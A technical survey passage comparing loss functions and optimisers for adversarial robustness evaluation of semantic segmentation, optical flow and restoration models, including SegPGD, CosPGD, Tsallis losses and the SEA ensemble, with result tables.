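Gu and colleagues found that the simplest remedy, leaving λ at 0 to ignore flipped pixels throughout, does not work well because some of the ignored pixels return to their correct class after a few steps. DAG also ignores flipped pixels, and in their tests on two adversarially trained models, a version of it did less damage than SegPGD for the same number of gradient computations.

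Reversion happens because the predictions at different pixels depend on the same input values. Suppose raising one colour value pushes pixel A towards a wrong class and pixel B equally strongly towards its correct class. A has just flipped, with p_y = 0.45, and B is still correct, with p_y = 0.55. An attack that masks flipped pixels lowers the colour value, which flips B but restores A. At the next step only A counts, so the attack raises the value again. It can go back and forth indefinitely, with one of the two pixels always correct. In a real image, the attack can change many other colour values and may find a change that flips both pixels, but the masked gradient contains no information about how a step will affect pixels already flipped.

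Croce and colleagues nevertheless built a strong attack on this principle, the masked cross-entropy:

L = −log p_y if the pixel is correct, and 0 if it is flipped

They acknowledged that the attack could oscillate because the loss is discontinuous. With two classes, the length of a pixel's gradient drops from about 0.71 to 0 as p_y falls below 0.5. DAG had used a mask with raw scores, and Metzen and colleagues had used one in targeted attacks, but nobody had tried masked cross-entropy in untargeted attacks with a fixed radius.

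Different step sizes may explain the different conclusions about masking. Gu and colleagues moved colour values by 0.01 per step, a third of the radius, so a single step could easily undo a recent flip. Croce and colleagues used APGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls.

APGD uses changes in the loss to measure progress. Masking sets a pixel's loss to zero once it flips, so the total can fall even when the attack is succeeding. Croce and colleagues therefore applied the mask only when computing the gradient and left it out of the loss that APGD monitors. This avoids the sudden drops, but the unmasked loss can still rise without the attack flipping more pixels.

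### CosPGD: weighting by agreement with the label

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a pixel has flipped with a continuous measure. They treat the class probabilities at a pixel as a vector p, and the correct label as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weight is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

w = p_y / ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities

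The weight needs no schedule. It is close to 1 when the model is confident in the correct class and close to 0 when it is confident in a wrong one. A pixel that has only just flipped keeps a substantial weight, so the attack keeps pushing it away from the correct class.

Agnihotri and colleagues argued that SegPGD's abrupt changes in weight make its steps erratic. They measured how much the image gradient changed from one step to the next over 100 steps on DeepLabv3. The change grew steadily under SegPGD but stayed stable under CosPGD, whose gradients also changed sign less often. The table gives the mIoU of two ordinary models on Pascal VOC at 8/255.

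| Model | Attack | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | PGD | 10.69 | 8.00 | 7.02 | 7.01 |
| DeepLabv3 | SegPGD | 6.76 | 4.86 | 3.84 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabv3 | CosPGD | 4.44 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| PSPNet | PGD | 13.79 | 7.59 | 5.44 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet | SegPGD | 9.19 | 4.70 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet | CosPGD | 7.03 | 2.15 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |

Ten steps of CosPGD do more damage than 100 steps of either rival. The mIoU figures do not support Agnihotri and colleagues' claim that CosPGD shows DeepLabv3 to be the more robust of the two models after very few steps, while SegPGD needs five. Under SegPGD, DeepLabv3 does have the higher mIoU from five steps on, but under CosPGD, PSPNet is still ahead at five steps and DeepLabv3 passes it only at ten. By then both models are below 1%, so the ranking hardly matters.

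CosPGD's lead is much smaller on models with real robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained UPerNet from Croce and colleagues with perturbations of up to 12/255, using APGD with each loss. After 10 steps, CosPGD had lowered mIoU to 21.51% and SegPGD to 22.17%. After 300 steps, SegPGD was ahead, at 11.27% to CosPGD's 12.66%.

The result also depends on how the attack turns scores into the vector p. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend softmax, but Croce and colleagues used a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which converts each score separately. If a flipped pixel has a score of 4 for the wrong class and 2 for the correct one, softmax gives it a weight of 0.13. A sigmoid turns both scores into values close to 1 and gives a weight of 0.67, so the pixel keeps most of its influence. In the 300-step test at 12/255, the sigmoid version left 21.09% mIoU, over eight points more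 than the softmax version. Croce and colleagues' published figures for CosPGD therefore probably understate its strength.

The attack has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Near p_y = 0, the product of the weight and the cross-entropy behaves like −p_y · log p_y, which shrinks as p_y falls. If the attack also differentiated the weight, with two classes it would push any pixel with p_y below about 0.41 back towards its correct class.

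While testing CosPGD on the DDC-AT PSPNet, Agnihotri and colleagues found an error in the attack code that Xu and colleagues had released. The code normalised images as if their colour values ran from 0 to 1, when they ran from 0 to 255. With the error corrected, six steps of the original attack left the model with 39.07% mIoU on Pascal VOC, higher than the 33.8% Xu and colleagues had reported, so the error did not explain the model's apparent robustness. Ten steps of the original attack lowered mIoU to 26.90%, and ten steps of CosPGD lowered it to 23.04%.

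SegPGD and CosPGD have since become standard tools. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) used both, along with PGD, in a survey of 76 segmentation models. At 8/255 and 20 steps, almost all the models failed so completely that the results could not show which designs were more robust.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence: a loss with a ceiling

Another way to limit the influence of flipped pixels is to choose a loss that levels off. Croce and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions by comparing each with their average. For a prediction p and a label that puts all its probability on class y, it simplifies to

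L = log 2 − ½ log(1 + p_y) + ½ p_y · log(p_y / (1 + p_y))

The Jensen-Shannon loss is 0 when p_y, the predicted probability of the correct class, is 1, and it cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. Lowering p_y from 0.01 to 0.001 at a flipped pixel adds 0.02 to the loss, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.49 at a correct pixel adds 0.19. With cross-entropy, the same changes add 2.30 and 0.61, so the flipped pixel contributes more. A rise in the Jensen-Shannon loss is therefore better evidence that the attack has flipped more pixels, which should also help APGD choose its step size.

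Differentiating the loss gives the weight relative to cross-entropy:

w = ½ p_y · log(1 + 1/p_y)

This weight goes to zero as p_y does, so the gradient vanishes at pixels that the model confidently misclassifies. A vanishing gradient can stall an attack on a classifier, which has only one prediction to change. A segmentation attack adds up the gradients of all the pixels, so when the gradients vanish at pixels it has already flipped, the remaining pixels determine the direction of the step.

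The same property is harmful in training, because a model would learn almost nothing from its most confident mistakes. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy.

The weakness of this loss as an attack is that its gradient fades slowly after a pixel flips. At p_y = 0.01, a flipped pixel still has about two thirds as much influence as a correct pixel at p_y = 0.9. With two classes, the gradient is largest near p_y = 0.32, so recently flipped pixels influence the attack most. This helps keep them from reverting, but reduces the influence of correct pixels that are harder to flip.

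### Tsallis cross-entropy: an adjustable weight

Matyasko and colleagues turned the choice of weight into a setting. Their 2026 attack, TsallisPGD, uses a family of losses with one parameter, q:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is simply 1 − p_y. For any q below 1, the loss has a ceiling of 1/(1 − q). Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

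w = p_y^(1−q)

The lower q is, the faster the weight falls as p_y decreases. For a two-class model, the length of the gradient is √2 · p_y^(1−q) · (1 − p_y). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p_y = 1/(1 − p_y), so the gradient is longest at

p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

With more classes, this is the peak of a lower bound on the length rather than of the length itself. At q = −2 the peak is at 0.75, among pixels still classified correctly. At q = 0 it is at 0.5, the decision boundary between two classes, and it moves to 0 as q approaches 1.

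TsallisPGD raises q evenly from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it first focuses on correct pixels with fairly confident predictions, then on those near the decision boundary, and finishes with cross-entropy as its loss. Matyasko and colleagues selected this range from six candidates using validation data and kept it for every model and radius. Like SegPGD's schedule, this schedule does not adapt to the image, and they suggest choosing q automatically at each step as future work.

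### The weights side by side

The table shows the influence of a correct pixel at p_y = 0.9 and a flipped one at p_y = 0.01, measured by the length of the gradient with respect to the scores. It assumes two classes, softmax probabilities and a constant weight in CosPGD. The last column gives the flipped pixel's share of the sum of the two lengths. Only the comparison within a row matters, because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient.

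| Loss | Weight w | Correct, p_y = 0.9 | Flipped, p_y = 0.01 | Flipped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.141 | 1.400 | 91% |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 if correct, 0 if flipped | 0.141 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if flipped | 0.106 | 0.350 | 77% |
| SegPGD, last step | about 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.700 | 91% |
| CosPGD | p_y/‖p‖ | 0.141 | 0.014 | 9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ p_y · log(1 + 1/p_y) | 0.048 | 0.032 | 40% |
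| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if flipped | 0.141 | 0 | 0% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 (start) | p_y³ | 0.103 | 0.0000014 | 0.001% |
| Tsallis, q = −0.5 (halfway) | p_y^1.5 | 0.121 | 0.0014 | 1% |
| Tsallis, q = 1 (end) | 1 | 0.141 | 1.400 | 91% |

SegPGD and TsallisPGD both end up close to cross-entropy, but SegPGD gets there much sooner. In this example, the correctly classified pixel has more influence for the first 18% of a SegPGD attack and the first 83% of a TsallisPGD attack.

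CosPGD and the masked loss look similar in the table because the flipped pixel there is far from the decision boundary. For a pixel that has just flipped, with p_y = 0.45, the gradient's length is 0.49 under CosPGD and still zero under the mask.

None of the five weights exceeds 1, so none strengthens the gradient of a correct pixel. The gradient still vanishes as p_y approaches 1, just as it does for an overconfident classifier. The new losses help confidently correct pixels only by reducing the influence of other pixels. Lowering q increases their relative influence the most, because it also reduces the influence of correct pixels that are less certain.

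### Which loss does the most damage

Croce and colleagues conjectured that the best loss depends on the perturbation radius. At a large radius, the attack can make the model confidently wrong about most of the image. Those pixels are unlikely to flip back to the correct class, so the attack can ignore them and work on the rest. At a small radius, many flipped pixels stay close to the decision boundary, so a loss that keeps some weight on them should do better.

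Their results on six adversarially trained models fit this well. At 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss gave lower pixel accuracy than the masked loss on all six, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. At 12/255, the masked loss gave the lower accuracy on all six, by 0.7 to 7.8 points. At 8/255, neither loss was consistently stronger.

The absolute size of the radius probably doesn't determine which loss works better. On an ordinarily trained UPerNet, the masked loss was better even at a radius of 0.25/255, leaving 71.2% of pixels correct compared with 72.4% for the Jensen-Shannon loss. An ordinary model may become confidently wrong under a perturbation that barely affects a robust one. But the result fits poorly with the part of the conjecture that says Jensen-Shannon works better when most pixels are still correct.

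Matyasko and colleagues tested this more directly by holding q fixed for a whole attack. They tried q = −3, −2, −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 on three adversarially trained models, running 300 steps of APGD each time. The table gives pixel accuracy. Its last column shows the result of taking the most damaging of several fixed-q attacks for each image.

| Model and dataset | Radius | Best q | Accuracy at best q | Accuracy at q = 1 | Several q combined |
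|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (DDC-AT), Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | −2 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 61.9 |
| PSPNet (DDC-AT), Cityscapes | 0.5/255 | −1 | 27.8 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| PSPNet (DDC-AT), Cityscapes | 1/255 | −1 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 0.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 0 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 12/255 | −1 | 31.5 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
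| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4/255 | 0.5 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 8/255 | 0 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 12/255 | −1 | 9.8 | 20.3 | 8.3 |

No single value of q is best in every case. On UPerNet and Segmenter, the best value falls from 0.5 to −1 as the radius grows. This agrees with the conjecture, since a lower q gives flipped pixels less weight. The DDC-AT model does not follow this pattern. The best q can also depend on the measure, as on the DDC-AT model at radius 0.25/255, where q = −2 gives the lowest accuracy but q = 0 gives the lowest mIoU.

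The exact value of q often matters little. On UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy is 32.3% at q = −3, 31.6% at −2 and 31.5% at −1. Cross-entropy (q = 1) leaves 52.4%, so most of the gain comes from moving away from it. But at 4/255, cross-entropy is within 0.2 points of the best setting and beats q = −3 by one point. Testing at a small radius could therefore make the choice of loss seem unimportant.

In a separate set of runs, sweeping q from −2 to 1 matched or slightly beat the best fixed value in all nine settings, by at most 0.8 points. Cross-entropy's results differed by up to 1.6 points between the two sets of runs, so this is weak evidence that the sweep is stronger than a well-chosen constant. The sweep is easier to use, because nobody has to choose q for each model and radius. It also had the best average rank in a comparison of six losses. However, it never did as much damage as several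 fixed values combined, which suggests that different images, and perhaps different pixels, are vulnerable to different weightings.

### Optical flow and image restoration

Some networks predict a quantity at every pixel instead of a class. Optical flow networks estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames, and image restoration networks estimate the colours of a sharp or noise-free picture. SegPGD and the masked loss do not carry over directly, because these predictions are more or less accurate and never flip from right to wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues designed CosPGD to cover these tasks too. They apply softmax to both the predicted and true values, then weight each pixel's loss by the cosine between the results. In a targeted attack the weight is 1 minus the cosine, so a pixel has less influence as its prediction approaches the target.

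The clearest gains came in targeted attacks on optical flow. Agnihotri and colleagues tried to make RAFT, a widely used flow network, predict no motion anywhere. They measured the average distance, in pixels, between the predicted motion and this target. With a perturbation radius of 8/255, 40 steps of CosPGD reduced the distance to 4.8 on KITTI 2015, a set of street scenes, while PGD reduced it to 7.3. On the animated film Sintel, the distances were 1.6 and 2.8. After three steps, the two attacks were nearly equal on both datasets. CosPGD performed about as well as PCFA, an attack designed for optical flow, when both limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

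In untargeted attacks on optical flow, CosPGD and PGD produced similar average errors. The results on deblurring were mixed. Deblurring is usually scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which is higher when the output is closer to the true image. The deblurring network NAFNet scored 32.87 on clean inputs. Five steps of CosPGD cut that to 8.67 and five steps of PGD to 10.27, but after 20 steps the two were almost level, at 5.81 and 5.95. On two other deblurring networks, the attacks were nearly tied throughout. On an adversarially trained NAFNet, PGD was stronger after five steps, cutting the score to 15.76, compared with 17.33 for CosPGD. The two attacks tied on image denoising.

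The reason for reweighting mostly does not apply to these untargeted attacks. Unlike a class label, an estimate of motion or colour can keep getting worse until it reaches the limits of the output, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that a few drastic errors can raise the average error as much as many small ones. In a targeted attack, a pixel that has reached its target needs no further change, so the case for shifting effort to other pixels is as strong as in segmentation.

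The softmax is also a questionable choice for these tasks because it depends only on the differences between its inputs. A pixel that moves five pixels to the right and five down therefore produces the same softmax output as a stationary one. An attack aiming for zero motion would give that pixel no weight, although its prediction is seven pixels from the target. In image restoration, black and white likewise produce the same softmax output, because each has three equal colour values.

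## 2023 and 2024: The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

No single loss does the most damage to every model at every radius, so Croce, Singh and Hein combined three of them in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It is meant to do for segmentation what AutoAttack does for classifiers. SEA attacks each image three times, using 300 steps of APGD each time, and keeps the most damaging result. Two of the attacks use the masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss to lower pixel accuracy, and the third is designed to lower mIoU. A first version appeared at an ICML workshop in 2023, and the final one at ECCV in 2024.

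### Attacking mIoU one image at a time

Because mIoU depends on the whole test set, Croce and colleagues attacked an upper bound on it that splits into contributions from each image.

For a class s, let TP_s be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, counted over the whole test set. Let FN_s be the number of its pixels that the model misses, and FP_s the number of pixels from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to s. Then

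IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s

Leaving FP_s out makes the denominator smaller or leaves it unchanged, so the fraction cannot shrink. N_s is the total number of pixels that belong to the class, and TP_s/N_s is therefore the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over the K classes, and splitting TP_s into the contributions TP_si of the individual images i, gives

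mIoU ≤ (1/K) · Σ_s TP_s/N_s = (1/K) · Σ_i Σ_s TP_si/N_s

An attack cannot change N_s, because N_s depends only on the annotators' labels. Each correct pixel of class s therefore adds 1/(K·N_s) to the bound, regardless of the other images. The attacker can lower the bound one image at a time, and if the bound reaches zero, so does mIoU.

If the earlier example of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels is the whole test set, the model's accuracy before the attack is 88/90 on the road and 6/10 on the pedestrian. The average of the two is 78.9%, and mIoU is 71.8%. After the attack flips the six correct pedestrian pixels, the average falls to 48.9% and mIoU to 44%. A correct pedestrian pixel counts nine times as much in the average as a correct road pixel, because there are nine times as many road pixels.

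False positives cause the gap between the two numbers. In the example, two road pixels labelled as pedestrian lower the pedestrian class's IoU from 60% to 50%, but its accuracy stays at 60%. An attack that targets only the bound therefore doesn't favor one wrong class over another, even though mIoU depends on which wrong class each pixel is assigned to.

The bound leads directly to a class-balanced version of the masked cross-entropy:

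L = (1/N_y) · (−log p_y) if the pixel is correct, and 0 if it is flipped

Croce and colleagues count N_y on the training images, so the attack uses no information from the test set. They compared five single attacks (their three, SegPGD and CosPGD) in 18 combinations of model and radius, and the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15, counting ties. On an adversarially trained UPerNet for Pascal VOC at 12/255, it left 6.7% mIoU and 36.9% pixel accuracy, compared with 10.3% and 31.5% for the unbalanced masked loss. The balanced attack does more harm to the small classes but leaves more pixels in the large ones correctly classified. At 4/255 on the same model, it was weaker than the Jensen-Shannon loss, leaving 67.4% mIoU compared with 64.9%.

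### Starting from a larger radius

In early experiments, the attacks sometimes got stuck whatever loss they used. A larger radius still brought accuracy down towards zero, so the gradients were pointing somewhere useful and the trouble lay in the search. Croce and colleagues therefore let the attack begin outside the permitted radius and tighten the limit as it goes, dividing the 300 steps in the ratio 3:3:4:

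1. Run APGD for 90 steps with a radius of 2ε.
2. Clip the best perturbation found so far to 1.5ε, and run another 90 steps from there.
3. Clip the best result of that stage to ε, and run the last 120 steps.

At ε = 8/255, the three limits are 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255. A colour value that has moved by 11/255 at the end of the second stage is reduced to a change of 8/255, while one that has moved by 5/255 stays where it is. The final image is within the original limit, so the accuracy measured on it is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

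Croce and Hein had used the same schedule in 2021 to attack classifiers under a limit on the sum of all the changes to an image, rather than on the largest change. That limit and the valid colour range together form a region that is hard to search. They hypothesize that raising the loss of thousands of pixels at once causes similar difficulties in segmentation.

They tested the schedule on the robust UPerNet by using 300 steps in three ways: one run at a constant radius, three runs of 100 steps from different random starts, and one run with the shrinking radius. The shrinking radius gave the lowest mIoU throughout and the lowest pixel accuracy for almost every loss at 8/255 and 12/255, with the largest gains at 12/255. Longer runs and random restarts, the usual ways to strengthen attacks in image classification, did worse here for the same amount of computation.

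Raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, the standard deviation of accuracy under SEA was at most 0.3 points. SEA's results are therefore reproducible, but every run could still miss the true worst case in the same way.

### Choosing the worst result for mIoU

Combining the three attacks is easy for pixel accuracy because the number of correct pixels in one image does not depend on the other images. For each image, SEA keeps the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels.

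mIoU is computed from pixel totals over the whole test set, so the best attack for one image can depend on the attacks chosen for the others. Suppose one attack turns some road pixels into "pedestrian" and another turns them into "car". The false pedestrians lower the pedestrian IoU only if the model still gets some real pedestrian pixels right in other images. If the attacks on those images have already flipped all of those pixels, the pedestrian IoU is already zero, so "car" is the better choice. The Pascal VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so there are 3^1449 ways to assign three attacks to them, a number with 692 digits.

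SEA approximates the best assignment with a greedy search:

1. Compute the test-set mIoU for each attack on its own, and assign the attack with the lowest value to every image.
2. Put the images in random order.
3. Go through them one at a time, and switch an image to another attack if this lowers the test-set mIoU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a whole round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes 5 to 10 rounds. It needs only the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack, so it takes almost no compute and never reruns the network. It can stop too early, at an assignment that two switches together would improve but no single switch would. The resulting mIoU is still a valid upper bound, because it comes from real attacked images.

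Choosing well between attacks matters about as much as designing an attack for mIoU. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, the masked loss alone left 10.3% mIoU and the Jensen-Shannon loss alone left 15.1%. Combining these two lowered mIoU to 6.0%, below the 6.7% from the balanced loss alone, and combining all three lowered it to 5.5%.

SEA selects attacked images separately for accuracy and for mIoU, so the two scores it reports for a model can come from different sets of attacked images. A real attacker might have to choose one set.

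### What SEA revealed

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD on six models, counting the background as a class. The table gives pixel accuracy for four of the models, with mIoU in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary training, Pascal VOC | 0.5/255 | 46.9 (24.0) | 43.0 (18.6) | 31.1 (8.6) |
| | 1/255 | 17.2 (8.1) | 12.9 (4.2) | 4.9 (0.6) |
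| PSPNet, DDC-AT, Pascal VOC | 2/255 | 7.1 (3.9) | 3.9 (2.2) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| | 8/255 | 4.5 (3.2) | 2.1 (1.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| UPerNet, robust, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 89.0 (65.6) | 88.7 (64.8) | 88.6 (64.9) |
| | 8/255 | 77.8 (47.3) | 74.2 (41.4) | 71.7 (34.6) |
| | 12/255 | 56.6 (26.4) | 45.3 (15.8) | 28.1 (5.5) |
| Segmenter, robust, ADE20K | 8/255 | 41.7 (9.7) | 38.5 (8.6) | 33.3 (5.4) |
| | 12/255 | 25.6 (4.9) | 17.4 (2.9) | 8.9 (1.1) |

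Under the ensemble attack, the DDC-AT model classifies practically no pixels correctly at 2/255, about a quarter of the radius it was trained for. Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still indicates some robustness there, but SegPGD's 3.9% is so low that either result shows the model is not robust.

The choice of attack matters more for partially robust models. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, SEA lowers accuracy by 17.2 points more than SegPGD and mIoU by 10.3 points more, the largest gaps between the two attacks in the comparison. The gaps between SEA and CosPGD are 28.5 and 20.9 points. But at 4/255, accuracy on this model differs by at most 0.4 points across the three attacks, and SegPGD lowers mIoU by 0.1 points more than SEA. Testing this model only at 4/255 would not have revealed that the older attacks were weak.

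SEA also takes 900 steps per image, while the attacks it was compared with took 300 each. The masked loss alone, with 300 steps, left 31.5% accuracy at 12/255, so running two more attacks contributed only 3.4 points of the 17.2-point gap.

### Four losses or three

The 2023 version of SEA ran four attacks instead of three. Croce and colleagues used the masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon loss, SegPGD's loss and a masked "spherical" loss, which lowers the correct class's score relative to the length of the score vector. The spherical loss was never the strongest of the four in 300-step runs on two robust models. Leaving it out still raised the robust UPerNet's accuracy at 12/255 from 27.3% to 29.4%, because the spherical loss did well on images where the others failed. The 2023 version selected attacks by accuracy alone and computed mIoU from the same images.

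For the final version, Croce and colleagues dropped the spherical loss and SegPGD's loss and added the balanced masked loss and the greedy search. The table compares the two versions on models whose clean scores are the same in both papers, again with mIoU in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Radius | Four losses, 2023 | Three losses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 71.2 (37.0) | 71.7 (34.6) |
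| | 12/255 | 27.4 (8.1) | 28.1 (5.5) |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 8/255 | 31.0 (7.1) | 33.3 (5.4) |
| | 12/255 | 6.8 (1.6) | 8.9 (1.1) |

The final version gives lower mIoU but higher accuracy than its predecessor. If these are the same trained models, the three-loss SEA overstates the Segmenter's accuracy at 8/255 by at least 2.3 points, and the earlier version is the better test of accuracy. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues combined several Tsallis attacks and lowered the UPerNet's accuracy at 12/255 to 27.2%, also slightly below SEA's figure, though SEA reached a lower mIoU (5.5% against 7.3%). The bounds have come closer together, but SEA evidently does not settle how robust any of these models is.

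### How much came from the loss, and how much from the optimiser

The comparison with SegPGD and CosPGD varied both the loss and the optimiser. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and a shrinking radius, but describe running SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD at a constant radius. They chose the PGD step sizes through a small search at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, then extrapolated to the other radii. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the older attacks were weaker because of their losses, their optimiser, or both.

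The 2023 version partly tests how much the optimiser matters. With SegPGD's loss and 100 steps on the robust UPerNet, accuracy under PGD and APGD differed by only 0.4 points at 8/255. At 12/255, accuracy was 45.8% under PGD and 43.3% under APGD, and at 16/255 it was 26.2% and 20.7%.

Some of the CosPGD results may also come from shorter runs than the 300 steps of PGD that the final paper describes. The results for the ordinary UPerNet at all three radii, and for the robust one at 8/255 and 12/255, are identical to the 2023 version's figures for 100 steps of APGD.

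Matyasko and colleagues later tested every loss with 300 steps of APGD, one random start and the shrinking radius. The table compares their results with the 2023 figures, which used 100 steps of APGD at a constant radius. All numbers are pixel accuracies for the robust UPerNet on Pascal VOC at 12/255.

| Loss | 100 steps, constant radius (2023) | 300 steps, shrinking radius (2026) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
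| Cross-entropy | 59.9 | 53.1 | 6.8 |
| SegPGD | 43.3 | 35.9 | 7.4 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 | 22.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 45.1 | 38.4 | 6.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 38.8 | 31.5 | 7.3 |

For four of the five losses, the longer run with the shrinking radius lowers accuracy by about 7 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the masked loss lowers it by 21 or 22 points in either column. On this model and radius, changing the loss therefore has about three times the effect of changing the schedule. Even with the better optimiser, plain cross-entropy leaves more than half of the pixels correct.

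CosPGD is the exception. Its 22-point difference is too large for the optimiser to explain, and is probably because Croce and colleagues computed its weights with a sigmoid. Matyasko and colleagues probably used softmax, since their 12.6% mIoU almost matches the result Agnihotri and colleagues got with softmax.

Together, the two papers' results suggest that the 2024 comparison overstated the advantage of the new losses, though neither paper draws this conclusion. In that comparison, at 12/255, SegPGD leaves accuracy 13.8 points higher than the masked loss does, and CosPGD leaves it 25.1 points higher. Under equal conditions, the gaps shrink to 4.4 and 3.1 points. At 8/255 the order reverses, and SegPGD and CosPGD are the stronger attacks, reducing accuracy to 73.0% and 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for the masked loss and 74.0% for Jensen-Shannon.

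Other differences in implementation could account for part of this, as both teams may have written their own versions of the older attacks. But the general set-up seems to match closely, since the two papers' accuracies on this model differ by at most 0.2 points at every radius for the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. SEA's own figures still hold, because they are upper bounds however the rival attacks were run. The results do mean that someone with an existing SegPGD or CosPGD evaluation could strengthen it considerably by changing only the optimiser.

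### Defences that hide their gradients

All three attacks in SEA rely on gradients, so Croce and colleagues warn that it can overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients, making them useless to an attacker. AutoAttack guards against this with a black-box component, but they left one out of SEA because designing an efficient version for segmentation was a separate research problem.

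The warning applies to two published defences for segmentation that try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary model. One uses an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct clean images), and the other uses a Wiener filter, a classical way to reduce noise. Their inventors tested them only against attacks with a limited budget, and similar defences for classifiers failed once researchers adapted their attacks to them.

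Some evidence suggests that adversarially trained models have useful gradients. Under the 2023 version of SEA, the robust UPerNet's accuracy fell from 71.2% at 8/255 to 27.4% at 12/255 and 4.2% at 16/255. A model with useless gradients would often stay accurate as the radius grows. Croce and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on their robust ADE20K Segmenter, which classifies 69.1% of pixels correctly on clean images. At 8/255, its accuracy was 68.6% under perturbations made on an ordinarily trained Segmenter and 63.1% under those made on a less robust adversarially trained one, compared with 33.3% under SEA. With DDC-AT, by contrast, transferred two-step perturbations had done more damage than the white-box attack. A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because perturbations often fail to transfer for other reasons.

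Soon afterwards, *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a black-box attack designed for segmentation, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label of each pixel, not scores or probabilities. Many attacks of this kind on classifiers start from a heavily altered image that is already misclassified, then shrink the change while keeping the label wrong. That approach doesn't carry over to segmentation, because shrinking the perturbation also reduces the damage and there is no single decision boundary to stay beyond. Reversion is a problem here too, because random changes to the whole image interfere with one another.

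Chen and colleagues therefore restricted the search. Their Discrete Linear Attack uses only perturbations made of horizontal or vertical lines, with every line shifted by either +ε or −ε. It works in two phases:

1. For the first fifth of the queries, try random patterns of lines, alternating between horizontal and vertical, and keep the one that gives the lowest mIoU on the image.
2. For the remaining queries, reverse the signs in the whole pattern, then in halves, quarters and ever smaller blocks, and keep each reversal that lowers mIoU further.

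On 150 Cityscapes images at 8/255, the attack cut an ordinary PSPNet from 77.83% mIoU to 2.14% with 50 queries. Square Attack, the random-search method in AutoAttack, left the same model with 49.18% after 200 queries. SegFormer held up better, keeping 18.12% after 50 queries on Cityscapes and falling from 43.74% to 28.91% on ADE20K.

These results do not show how well the attack would serve as SEA's missing component. The models tested were undefended, and white-box attacks break such models at a small fraction of 8/255. Going from 50 to 200 queries also lowered PSPNet's mIoU by only 0.08 points and SegFormer's by 0.34 on Cityscapes. The attack might therefore barely affect an adversarially trained model. It could still expose hidden gradients if it did more damage than white-box attacks to the defences that hide them, but tests on undefended models cannot show whether it would.

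*SegPAR* (2026) introduces an attack that also uses only predicted labels but limits changes to a small number of pixels, so its results measure a different kind of robustness from SEA's. The paper describes decision-based attacks on segmentation as a subject that researchers have only recently begun to explore.

### What benchmarks use

SEA has not become the standard for segmentation that AutoAttack is for classifiers. The 2025 survey in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* used PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 steps each, and took the lowest resulting mIoU as a model's reliability. The stated reason for stopping at 20 steps is that earlier work had found this number sufficient, especially for comparing models.

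A 2022 retest by Gu and colleagues contradicts that reasoning for adversarially trained models. On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT still scored higher than plain three-step adversarial training after 20 steps of PGD, but lower after 100. Taking the lowest score for the whole dataset also gives a looser bound than choosing the worst attack for each image.

For ordinary models at 8/255, the short attacks are strong enough, because they already make nearly every prediction wrong. The survey also tested attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and under these some models, such as SegFormer with a large backbone, kept part of their performance. Models that were more accurate on clean images also tended to perform better under these attacks. Because some performance remained, longer attacks might lower the scores and perhaps change the models' ranking.

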